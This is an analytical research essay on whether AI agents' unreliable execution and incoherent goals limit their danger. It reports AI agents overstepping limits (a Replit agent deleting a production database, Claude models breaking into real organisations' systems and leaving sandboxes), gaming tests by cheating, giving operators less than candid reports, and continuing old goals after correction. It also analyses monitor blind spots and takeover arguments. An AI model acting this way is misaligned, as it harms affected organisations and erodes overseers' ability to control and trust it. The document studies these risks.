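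Making an agent consistent also takes effort that could instead make it better at judging bids or spotting fraud, and checking every preference against every other takes a great deal of computation. An agent with cyclic preferences may also have a reason not to give consistent ones to its successor. If it prefers C to A as part of a cycle, it won't want a successor that pays to exchange C for A. Company boards can have cyclic preferences because they vote by majority, and many still run successful companies. Bales concludes that agents may face some pressure to become consistent, mostly in situations that they often meet and where other people could exploit them.

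Developers may have little financial incentive to fix an inconsistency in an agent's goals. Suppose the inconsistency affects one contract in 500 and costs a company $2 each time, or 0.4 cents per contract on average. Suppose also that badly formatted orders affect one contract in 50 and cost $20 each, or 40 cents per contract. A developer would gain a hundred times as much by fixing the formatting, so even if both problems were equally easy to fix, the inconsistency could last for years.

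Grace also leaves open how strong the pressure is and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent over hundreds of thousands of years. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that the pressure applies only to things that have preferences and that it may be too weak to matter.

The theoretical argument therefore supports only the prediction that agents will tend to become more consistent where inconsistency causes a loss to them or the people who control them, and one of them can notice and correct it. Inconsistency between contexts often causes no such loss. Trhlik and colleagues found that models exchange one outcome for another at different rates in a school essay and a Reddit post, which is the mistake Alice made with the apples and oranges. But Alice lost fruit because all her trades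 came out of one basket, whereas an essay and a Reddit post share no budget. The pressure to become consistent should be stronger on an agent that manages a single budget across many kinds of work.

### Training on long tasks

Training can reduce an agent's inconsistencies without the agent noticing them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt in which the agent abandons the task to pursue something else usually scores badly.

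Long tasks make this pressure much stronger. Suppose an agent has probability *k* of keeping to its task goal at each step, makes no other mistakes, and fails if it abandons the goal even once. As with the steps of a plan, its chance of success over *n* steps is *k*ⁿ.

| Chance of keeping the goal at each step | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

The steadier agent succeeds only slightly more often on five-step tasks, so training on them favors steadiness only weakly, but it succeeds more than twice as often on hundred-step tasks. Developers who train agents on increasingly long tasks should therefore get agents that stick to their task goals, even if nobody tries to reduce goal drift.

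The same reasoning doesn't extend easily to standing goals. If a grader scores each task separately, an agent loses nothing by wanting one thing in the first task and the opposite in the next. An agent with no standing goals that adopts whatever goal it receives would earn full marks. So would an agent with a strong standing wish for high scores that treats each instruction as a means to them, and their rewards would be identical.

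Training for better results could make Agent B consistently honest or consistently dishonest, depending on what the graders see. Suppose developers train B to write specifications and score bids as separate jobs. They grade the specifications on whether they are complete and legal, and the scoring on whether it picks the best bid. B can slant the specification, score the bids fairly and get full marks for both, so training does nothing to resolve the conflict between the two. If the developers instead grade whole contracts on value for money, the slanted specifications lower B's marks, and training should push it to buy honestly at both stages. But suppose the graders judge value from reports that the winning supplier writes about itself, and B's favoured supplier exaggerates more than its rivals. Contracts that go to this supplier then get the best marks, and training pushes B to favour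 it when scoring the bids too.

Standing goals might also spread from rewarded behaviour to situations that training never covered, as the aim of going right did in the game with the moved coin. But a language model trains on thousands of tasks with different goals, so it is less likely to learn any one of them as a standing goal. All the tasks reward passing the grader's test, which makes a standing goal of passing tests more plausible than one of favouring a supplier. The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol would fit such a goal, but it would also fit a model that took passing the test to be its goal in each separate task.

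### What the experiments show so far

Menon and colleagues' results fit the training argument for task goals, since drift under direct pressure nearly vanished while agents became able to complete much longer tasks. But some of the newer models also kept pursuing their old goal after the researchers had replaced it. Training may have rewarded continuing work already under way, which can't be distinguished from sticking to the assigned goal until that goal changes.

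Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an optimiser, but the models had only one target to learn, so we can't tell from their improvement with size whether greater skill makes separate goals more consistent with each other.

The other studies of preferences and goals compare finished models that differ in size, reasoning or age. This is how their results line up:

| What changed | Execution | Contradictions within a context | Differences between contexts | Goal drift |
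|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | More accurate, but often no more consistent between runs | Fewer cycles, but no steady gain in the test with small improvements | No clean comparison, but greatest in the most capable of five models | No clean comparison |
| Reasoning switched on | Usually better on problems with several steps | Clear gains in one model family, mixed results elsewhere | Present with and without reasoning | Better recovery in some models |
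| Newer generation | Much longer tasks, slightly better reliability | Fewer cycles as capability rises | No clean comparison | Little under direct pressure, but several models continue drift they inherit |

Comparisons of the same model with reasoning switched on and off are the most informative. Reasoning seems to help both execution and coherence, with exceptions such as GLM-4.5, whose preferences became less coherent. The gains also vary by subject. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 58% to 86% on global politics but only from 29% to 36% on personal freedom. They suggest that reasoning brings out order already present in a model's preferences but can't create it. Even where execution and coherence improve together, one may not cause the other, since extra thinking time could help each separately. Larger models don't reliably have more coherent preferences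 or behave more consistently between runs.

Ajayi and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after test of training by also testing a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text, before its developers trained it to act as an assistant. In 10.1% of cases, this early version's win rates never fell as the outcomes improved, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Part of the gap may come from the method. The researchers read the early version's preferences directly from its token probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a fall. They made the finished model choose, and models in the study mostly chose the same option every time, which hides small dips. A smooth rising curve fitted both versions' results about equally well. The finished model had also been through many kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on long tasks.

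Differences between contexts are the strongest evidence against the idea that greater capability makes models more coherent. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models for significant changes between contexts in how they compared countries, running 60 tests per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, changed in 33 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable, changed in 15. The other three changed in 20 to 22.

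Five models is a small sample, however. Even if sensitivity were unrelated to capability, the most capable model would be the most sensitive and the least capable the least sensitive in about one in 20 such studies. The models also come from four companies and differ in training data, age and design, any of which could explain the result. A more capable model may also simply be better at judging what each context calls for. Neither Trhlik and colleagues nor Ajayi and colleagues measured how well their models carry out long tasks, so the link to execution is inferred from the models' general reputation.

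To test this directly, researchers could train three copies of one model, the first on many short tasks, the second on long tasks that combine several kinds of work, and the third on text alone for just as long as the second. At regular intervals they would measure how often each copy succeeds on new tasks, how often it contradicts itself within a context, how much its answers differ between contexts, and how far its goals drift. The most informative questions would be about matters that no grader had ever scored, such as which of two charities deserves a donation. If the copy trained on long tasks gave increasingly similar answers to those questions across contexts while the other copies didn't, training for execution would be making the model's standing goals more coherent. If only its goal drift fell, training would have taught it to finish the task it was given without making its standing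 goals more coherent.

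## Which dangers each limit prevents

Better execution would make both agents A and B more dangerous, but by different amounts. The difference depends on how long the harmful plan takes and on whether B's aim comes and goes at random.

### A long plan and a short one

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a plan to favour one supplier takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. Agent A always aims to favour the supplier and succeeds at 90% of steps. Agent B succeeds at 99.9% of steps but has that aim in only 90% of its sessions, each independent of the others.

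If the plan takes one step in each of 20 sessions, the step-success formula gives A a chance of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. B must have the aim and complete the step in every session, so its chance is (0.9 × 0.999)²⁰, also about 12%. If the whole plan fits into one session, A's chance stays the same, but B needs the aim only once, so its chance rises to 0.9 × 0.999²⁰, or about 88%.

| Agent | 20 steps over 20 sessions | 20 steps in one session |
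|---|---|---|
| A, 90% of steps succeed | 12% | 12% |
| B, 99.9% of steps succeed | 12% | 88% |
| A, improved to 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| B, improved to 100% | 12% | 90% |

On long plans, the managers would see both agents fail about seven times out of eight. Better execution would remove nearly all the protection that A's failures provide, but B would still fail about as often even with perfect execution. B becomes dangerous on long plans only if it has the same aim in more of its sessions. If the training that improved its execution also gave it the aim in 99.9% of sessions, it would complete the long plan about 96% of the time.

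These figures hold only if every failure is final, which is often not the case for either agent. If a session without the aim merely adds nothing to the plan, B can continue in a later one, and will need about 22 sessions on average to complete 20 steps. A can retry a failed step, which raises its chance of eventually succeeding. So A's mistakes protect the company only if they alert someone or do damage that A can't repair, and B's honest sessions protect it only if they undo or reveal the earlier work. An honest session may protect the company better than a mistake, because B can explain a slanted specification in full if it is looking at the specification and someone asks, whereas one of A's mistakes might leave only a clue.

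### Aims that return with the work

The assumption of independence matters even more. Context affects models' preferences in structured ways, and B's aim appears in one kind of work. Suppose B always has the aim in the 90% of its sessions that involve this work and never in the rest. The average is the same as before, but a 20-session plan confined to this work now succeeds 98% of the time, while a plan that needs even one step from any other work almost always fails. Anyone who knew only the average would predict a 12% success rate for both plans.

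If B could predict, while it has the aim, that its later sessions would score bids fairly, it might also prefer a scheme that never depends on scoring them.

Agents that work together are often not independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on how agents spread cheating, defined as passing an automated check without properly doing the task. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

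Suppose a harmful job needs ten agents to cheat. If each does so independently with a probability of 33%, all ten will cheat about once in 65,000 attempts. If the first cheats with that probability, and each of the others cheats with a probability of 94% after seeing an accepted cheat, the chance that all ten cheat is 0.33 × 0.94⁹, or about 19%. Catching the first cheat does not reliably stop the others, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected behavior on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

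Some of these agents may have seen that a cheat was accepted and taken this as evidence of what their employer wanted. If so, their aim stayed the same and only their view of the task changed. This makes no difference to the independence calculation, because one agent's behaviour still became part of the others' context, and they followed it.

### Three kinds of harm

A long covert plan spreads over many tasks and depends on people not noticing. Other harm begins and ends within one task, such as leaking a competitor's bid. An accident is harm that serves none of the agent's aims. The table assumes the agent has a harmful aim at least some of the time, although accidents can happen without one.

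| | Goals coherent | Goals incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution reliable | Long covert plan: likely to succeed. Harm within one task: likely to succeed. Accidents: rare. | Long covert plan: unlikely to succeed, unless the aim returns with the work it needs. Harm within one task: likely to succeed when the aim is present. Accidents: rare, mostly from clashing aims. |
| Execution unreliable | Long covert plan: unlikely to succeed. Harm within one task: can succeed if it takes few steps. Accidents: common. | Long covert plan: very unlikely to succeed. Harm within one task: can succeed if it takes few steps and the aim is present. Accidents: common. |

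The two limits compound on long plans. An agent with A's original execution and B's patchy aim would complete the 20-session plan only about 1.5% of the time. Neither limit does much to prevent harms that take only a few steps. Leaking a bid, for example, might take two steps, which even the original A would complete 81% of the time.

Poor execution can also cause serious damage by accident, which incoherent goals mostly don't. Suppose A and B each do 1,000 steps of ordinary, honest work, and one mistake in 100 causes serious damage. At 90% reliability, A makes about 100 mistakes and has a 63% chance of causing serious damage at least once. At 99.9%, B makes about one mistake and has a 1% chance. The error rate that prevents A from completing long schemes also makes it dangerous to use for ordinary work, even if it has no bad aims.

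Unreliable execution matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may be a useful assistant even if it succeeds at only 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest, because a person reviews its output before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable if it acts alone. They contrast current practice with aviation, where regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

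### The Replit deletion and other accidents

In 2025, an AI assistant made by the programming software company Replit deleted a production database, the kind a live service depends on, even though its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as an example of an agent that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use.

The deletion was probably an accident, which would put it in the bottom row of the table, because destroying the database would have served few aims that a coding assistant might plausibly have. But an agent strongly driven to finish its task might also have ignored the instruction because it was in the way. That would be harm within one task by an agent that executed its aim quite well. A single event can't show which explanation is right, and it gives no evidence about whether the assistant's goals were coherent. Investigators would need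 to replay the run from just before the deletion, with and without a reminder of the instruction.

It is even harder to tell whether the damage in other reports came from clumsy work or a misplaced aim. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers 3,607 user reports. Of these, 17.2% include destructive actions and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. The most common label, "overeagerness" (43.4%), could cover either cause. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody verified the events. The reports show that agents cause damage but not how often, because the total number of runs is unknown.

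### When Claude models entered real systems

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

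| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package and got into a security company's database | Usually as part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | As part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | As real, but part of the exercise |
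| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after disabling its own target by accident | Almost always as part of the exercise |

Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in a biased way that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts by the models to conceal their actions.

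The first three incidents fit the top row of the table, as harm within one task. A task goal and a willingness to cross boundaries for it were enough to cause harm, without a lasting hidden aim. The models' execution was far from perfect but good enough to do damage. Mythos 5 took well over a thousand actions to publish its package and kept recovering from failed attempts. With better execution, it would probably have done more harm. The Opus 4.6 incident is more mixed because it began with an ordinary blunder. The model then tried to abort the task, but a second configuration error prevented this, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A more reliable agent might never have got into that position.

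If Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that everything was simulated, its break-in would look more like an accident. Anthropic's first report, in July, covered three of the incidents, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. It now thinks it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

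The researchers also replayed the run with stronger evidence that the target was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, this evidence raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route. For Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it engaged with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data.

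These models are much harder to place in a column of the table. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope just before Mythos 5 took harmful actions. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped 90% of the time.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

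A model that consistently aimed to respect the limits shouldn't need a reminder on every turn, and one that aimed to ignore them shouldn't obey so often. The result suggests incoherence, with the model's recent activity leading it away from the instruction, but the model may also have lost track of the limits.

The internal research model shows why it matters whether a model's decisions about stopping are independent. It had stopped on its own after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still be going after 100 actions in about 57% of runs, and after 500 in about 6%. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

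The finding that the models concealed nothing is fairly well supported for these four incidents. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers told it that its operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. Its reports to people were therefore not entirely candid, although Anthropic found no sign that it was knowingly lying. The finding also doesn't cover a separate British evaluation. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes unauthorised actions online by agents from both companies. METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents independently.

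The agents acted openly but weren't discovered quickly. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only after assembling more transcripts in August. One of the company's monitors, which checks transcripts after the fact, would have flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Calculations like the one for agent A assume that a visible mistake ends the plan, but these agents worked openly for hours.

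### What a clean test record is worth

Anthropic saw no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its pre-release tests. The company had never tried a security exercise with conflicting evidence about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope.

More testing of the same kind might not have helped. If an agent misbehaves at random in 1% of sessions, whatever kind of work it is doing, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test sessions without an incident, so a clean record is good evidence that an agent isn't like this. But if B is misaligned only when it writes specifications, and all 300 sessions are about scoring bids, it will pass every time. The less coherent an agent's goals are, the less can be inferred from its good behaviour in one kind of work about how it will behave in another.

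Anthropic later built simulated scenarios that imitate the incidents, which show how much a model's results can depend on the scenario. In a security exercise, the researchers counted runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In ordinary programming and data work, they counted attempts to leave the sandbox, the closed environment the model was supposed to stay in.

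| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, so a model's rank in one scenario doesn't help predict its rank in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but caused severe harm in a third of the security runs. But eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and Anthropic warns that the order may depend on details of the automated tester, which is designed to provoke misbehaviour. The models were also right to suspect a simulation this time, and the newer ones acted harmfully only after stating that they were in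 one.

Independent figures now exist for cheating as well. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs agents through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, give these rates for December 2026:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
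| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Most of this cheating probably counts as harm within one task, because the agent takes a shortcut to a result it has the skill to pursue. Some cases could be accidents. In one example, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This looks similar to the Replit deletion, and the agent may simply have failed to check.

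The average cheating rate doesn't show whether a model's goals are coherent. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average only 4%, but a company whose daily work resembled that scenario would see it cheat every day. The rates may also be too low if some cheating went undetected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the rates from its own cheating tests as lower bounds for this reason.

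The headline quotation in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) is based on the assumption that cheating on small jobs predicts worse behaviour elsewhere, and Anthropic has some evidence that it does. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Cheating can therefore spread from training tasks to much more serious behaviour, at least after deliberate training. A low rate of cheating on a test is weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger, because the agent may cheat on work that the test left out. Gray Swan publishes its results for each test environment, so a company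 can look up the ones closest to its own work instead of relying on the average.

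## Arguments about agent danger that treat the two limits as one

The wording of published arguments about agent danger can mislead people about an agent's aims, just as an average cheating rate can. Words such as "coherent" and "reliable" can describe either how well an agent acts or what it aims at. An argument that switches between these meanings can look sound when it isn't, and numbering its premises makes the switch easier to find.

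### Erratic failures as a reason for comfort

People who find agents' failures reassuring tend to reason roughly like this:

1. When AI agents fail at long, difficult tasks, they fail incoherently, with results that differ from one attempt to the next.
2. Incoherent behaviour doesn't serve a stable aim.
3. So agents that fail in this way have no stable aim.
4. An agent with no stable aim won't keep pursuing a misaligned one.
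5. So advanced agents may cause accidents, but they are unlikely to pursue misaligned aims consistently.

Hägele and colleagues come close to treating the two limits as one. They found that variance makes up a larger share of models' errors when the models reason for longer. They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably "not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal" and will be more like industrial accidents. In the comments under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers later agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

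"Incoherent" describes results in premise 1, where another attempt might have turned out differently, but it describes aims in premise 2. Agent A always aims to make the same supplier win, yet its failures are scattered because it makes mistakes at different steps on different contracts. Premise 3 also leaves out successful attempts. If a second attempt at a software task often passes tests that the first one failed, the model was probably trying to pass them both times, which is some evidence of a steady task goal.

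One of the researchers' own examples also conflates unreliable execution with incoherent goals. In a passage of their blog post quoted in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The researchers offer this as an industrial accident, but the meltdown happens because the AI stops trying to run the plant, not because it makes a mistake while running it. Its execution may still be reliable, since it may be reading the poetry very well.

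Scattered failures are still evidence of something. Suppose a company thinks its purchasing agent must be one of three kinds, each equally likely at first, and then sees that its failures are scattered. With some invented likelihoods, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Kind of agent | Chance before | Chance that its failures would be scattered | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wrong aim, skilful | 33% | 10% | 5% |
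| Steady wrong aim, clumsy | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| Aims that keep changing | 33% | 90% | 47% |

The evidence nearly rules out a skilful agent with a steady wrong aim, which is the most dangerous of the three today. But the chance that the agent has a steady wrong aim, whether it is skilful or clumsy, falls only from 67% to 53%. Most of that 53% is the chance of a clumsy agent, which would become dangerous if its execution improved.

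Even if the argument were sound as far as premise 4, it would be only limited reassurance. A commenter under *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that humans sabotage themselves too, yet they control the earth, including the fate of gorillas. The comparison is imperfect because people control the earth as societies, whose laws and records outlast any one person's change of mind, though agents can also leave files and instructions for one another.

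A sound version of the argument would be about execution alone: long plans will usually fail as long as agents often make mistakes that can end them. This version is less reassuring because error rates are falling. The original reassurance was also narrower than it sounds, since the researchers add in the blog post that "coherent pursuit of poorly chosen goals that we trained for remains a problem".

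### "Adequate execution coherence"

Carlsmith set out a list of conditions for dangerous power-seeking in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and revised it in 2025. The later version comes to this:

1. The agent can search for plans, choose between them and execute them.
2. Planning of this kind drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
3. It has adequate execution coherence.
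4. It considers plans that involve seeking power.
5. It cares about causing certain outcomes in the world.
6. It cares about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it.
7. Seeking power looks better to it, overall, than its best alternative.

An agent that meets all seven conditions will seek power, and Carlsmith thinks developers are on course to build agents that meet the first six, or something close to them.

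Condition 3 is about whether an agent's priorities stay consistent, though its name suggests skill. The 2024 definition first requires that the plan "actually gets executed", which an agent could fail to do through clumsiness alone. But the explanation that follows mentions only a later, contradictory priority that makes the plan fail, and the 2025 version adds this restriction to the definition. The gym example is also about priorities, since the person knows how to get there and use the equipment.

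Skill appears elsewhere on the list, since condition 1 includes the ability to execute plans and condition 7 depends partly on the agent's chance of success. The list would still be clearer if condition 3 were split into two conditions, one requiring that the agent carry out its steps well enough and the other that no later priority override the plan. Carlsmith treats each condition as a place where people could intervene, and these two call for different interventions. For example, dividing work into short sessions with fresh instructions might interrupt a plan without making the agent less skilful.

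The split also changes the calculation behind condition 7. Carlsmith's example is an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to go on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances (ambition, *A*), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take (inhibition, *I*), how much she fears failing (failure aversion, *F*) and how happy she is in her job (satisfaction, *S*). Carlsmith gives no formula, but if *p* is her chance of success, a simple version is that she steals if

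*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 10, *F* is 50 and *S* is 20. At the 50% chance of success in Carlsmith's example, both sides equal 20, so she has no reason to prefer either option.

Suppose an AI agent has the same preferences, a chance *k* of keeping to the plan until the end, and a chance *s* of carrying it out successfully if it does. Its chance of success is *k* × *s*. If *k* is 40% and *s* is 90%, that chance is 36%, and the attempt isn't worthwhile. Perfect execution would raise it only to 40%, still not enough. An agent that knew this about itself would not start, however skilful it became.

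But this treats a plan that the agent abandons as being just as bad for it as a plan that people catch. Carlsmith notes that some failures may be fairly harmless from the schemer's point of view. If an agent that loses interest simply returns to its ordinary work, worth *S*, the condition becomes

*k*[*s*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *s*)*F*] + (1 − *k*)*S* > *S*

For any *k* above zero, *k* cancels and the condition becomes *s*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *s*)*F* > *S*. With *s* at 90%, the left side is 76 and the agent has a clear reason to start. Unsteady aims may then stop it from finishing, but they don't deter it from trying. Clumsiness still does, because a botched step is more likely to get it caught.

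Carlsmith argues that developers already look for execution coherence, because customers want agents that can finish a week-long coding project or run a company. This argument is convincing for skill and for keeping to an assigned task, though skill at a coding project may not include skill at hiding things from an auditor. It is much less convincing for keeping to a plan that nobody assigned, because developers want agents to abandon such plans. If an agent starts to rig a contract and its honesty then overrides the plan, it fails condition 3, as its developers would want.

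In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith similarly concedes that the classic case for condition 6, long time horizons, is generally weak, because an AI doesn't need to care about the whole future to make money over the next year. The same caution should apply to the half of condition 3 about priorities when a plan is spread over separate tasks.

### Deception over long contexts

Menon and colleagues remark in the introduction to their goal-drift study that risks from deception are currently limited by "agents' inability to steadfastly pursue goals over long contexts". They add that agents which resist drift wouldn't have this limitation and might also lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Their reasoning seems to be:

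1. To deceive or manipulate people over a long period, an agent has to keep pursuing a goal through a long context.
2. Current agents can't do this.
3. So the risk from their deception is limited.
4. Agents that resist drift will be more dangerous.

Premise 2 fits the older models in the original trading experiment but conflicts with Menon and colleagues' later findings. Almost all the newer models kept to their instructed goal through 30 steps of pressure. In the emergency-room simulation, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning drifted under ordinary pressure. Several models also continued the drift they inherited from GPT-4o mini. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise: many agents can hold a goal but may lose it when the context contains a record of someone pursuing a different one.

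Thirty steps is also short for a serious deception. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment with ten random seeds, which gives 300 steps per model. If a model never drifts in 300 independent steps, its rate of drift could still be as high as about 1% per step, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would have about a 0.004% chance of holding its goal for 1,000 steps. Steps within a run aren't really independent, which makes the test weaker. The results disprove a general inability to hold goals, but they don't show that agents can hold one for months.

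The meaning of "goal" also changes. In the experiments, it means a task goal that stays in the agent's instructions throughout, whereas long-term deception would usually serve an aim that nobody wrote down. A standing goal from training might last longer than an instruction, because it affects the model's choices whatever the context contains. But the agent might instead lose track of a secret plan because it can't safely keep notes on it.

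Another of their tests suggests that holding on to a goal involves more than one ability. They put one goal in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, and instructed the agent in a user message to pursue the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had drifted badly in other tests. The Gemini models consistently followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably when the researchers rewrote the system prompt. If obeying a written goal over a rival instruction doesn't predict resistance to drift, resistance to drift may be a poor guide to how firmly an agent holds an unwritten aim.

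Deception also takes skill. An agent might want to mislead an auditor throughout and still contradict a lie it told 200 steps earlier. "Inability to steadfastly pursue" could describe this agent or one that stops wanting to deceive, but only the first would become more dangerous just by making fewer mistakes. A lie about a single job doesn't require a lasting goal, so premise 1 holds only for deception that has to last.

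Premise 4 still holds if it is limited to agents with a hidden aim, since greater resistance to drift removes one obstacle to such an agent's plans. The worry about correction has more direct support, because two of the models kept maximising profits after the researchers changed the goal. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models had missed the change or deliberately ignored it.

### Longer tasks and one grand goal

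The rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete leads some people to the opposite conclusion:

1. AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks.
2. Completing a long task requires an agent to stay coherent for a long time.
3. So agents are becoming more coherent.
4. A coherent agent directs everything it does towards one goal.
5. Control over the world would help with almost any such goal.
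6. So a takeover by AI is becoming more likely.

A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* defends the first three steps. The commenter finds it ridiculous that agents would get less coherent as they improve, when the industry is eager to do well on METR's "maintain coherence over longer spans of time" benchmark. In a later reply, the commenter accepts that a system could be very capable at familiar problems without such coherence, but argues that solving a new problem takes a long chain of inferences, each building on the last, and that AI companies want systems that can do this. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith describes the remaining steps, observing that high-level arguments for AI risk tend to move quickly from abstract properties such as "coherence" to the usefulness of power, and from there to the assumption that the rational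 strategy is to take over the world.

"Coherent" changes meaning between premises 3 and 4. In premise 3, it means keeping a steady goal throughout a task and leaving few mistakes uncorrected, which a long task requires. METR measures only whether the agent succeeds. In premise 4, it means having aims that agree across everything the agent does. Agents can complete week-long tasks for a thousand customers with different goals, so success on long tasks does not show that an agent is coherent in the second sense.

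The phrase "time horizon" can cause a similar confusion. METR uses it to mean a length of task, whereas Carlsmith uses it to mean how far ahead an agent cares about the consequences of its actions. An agent with a METR horizon of a week may not care about anything that happens after the task ends.

The commenter who distinguished relative from absolute coherence thinks that a basic case for AI risk doesn't need premises 3 and 4. People take up new projects without needing them to serve one grand project. The commenter's own case for danger is simpler:

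1. It is normal for a capable mind to have some values, meaning opinions about what things should be like.
2. If one party is far more capable than another, the weaker party's opinions won't matter for long.
3. So if AI becomes far more capable than people, people's opinions about the world will soon stop mattering.

The commenter compares humanity to an ant colony next to a much more capable neighbour. The comparison works even if the neighbour has no settled plans. People destroy anthills while building roads, houses and car parks. They build these for many unrelated reasons, none of them to harm ants, and have in common only that they don't care much about ants.

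This is a good reply to anyone reassured by incoherent goals alone, but it doesn't establish that the danger is near. Premise 2 assumes an enormous gap in capability, which would require very good execution. Incoherence could also help people in this scenario, whereas the ants get no such help from the builders. Developers train agents to care about honesty and avoiding harm, and an agent that cares about people in most contexts might stop or report something harmful it began in another.

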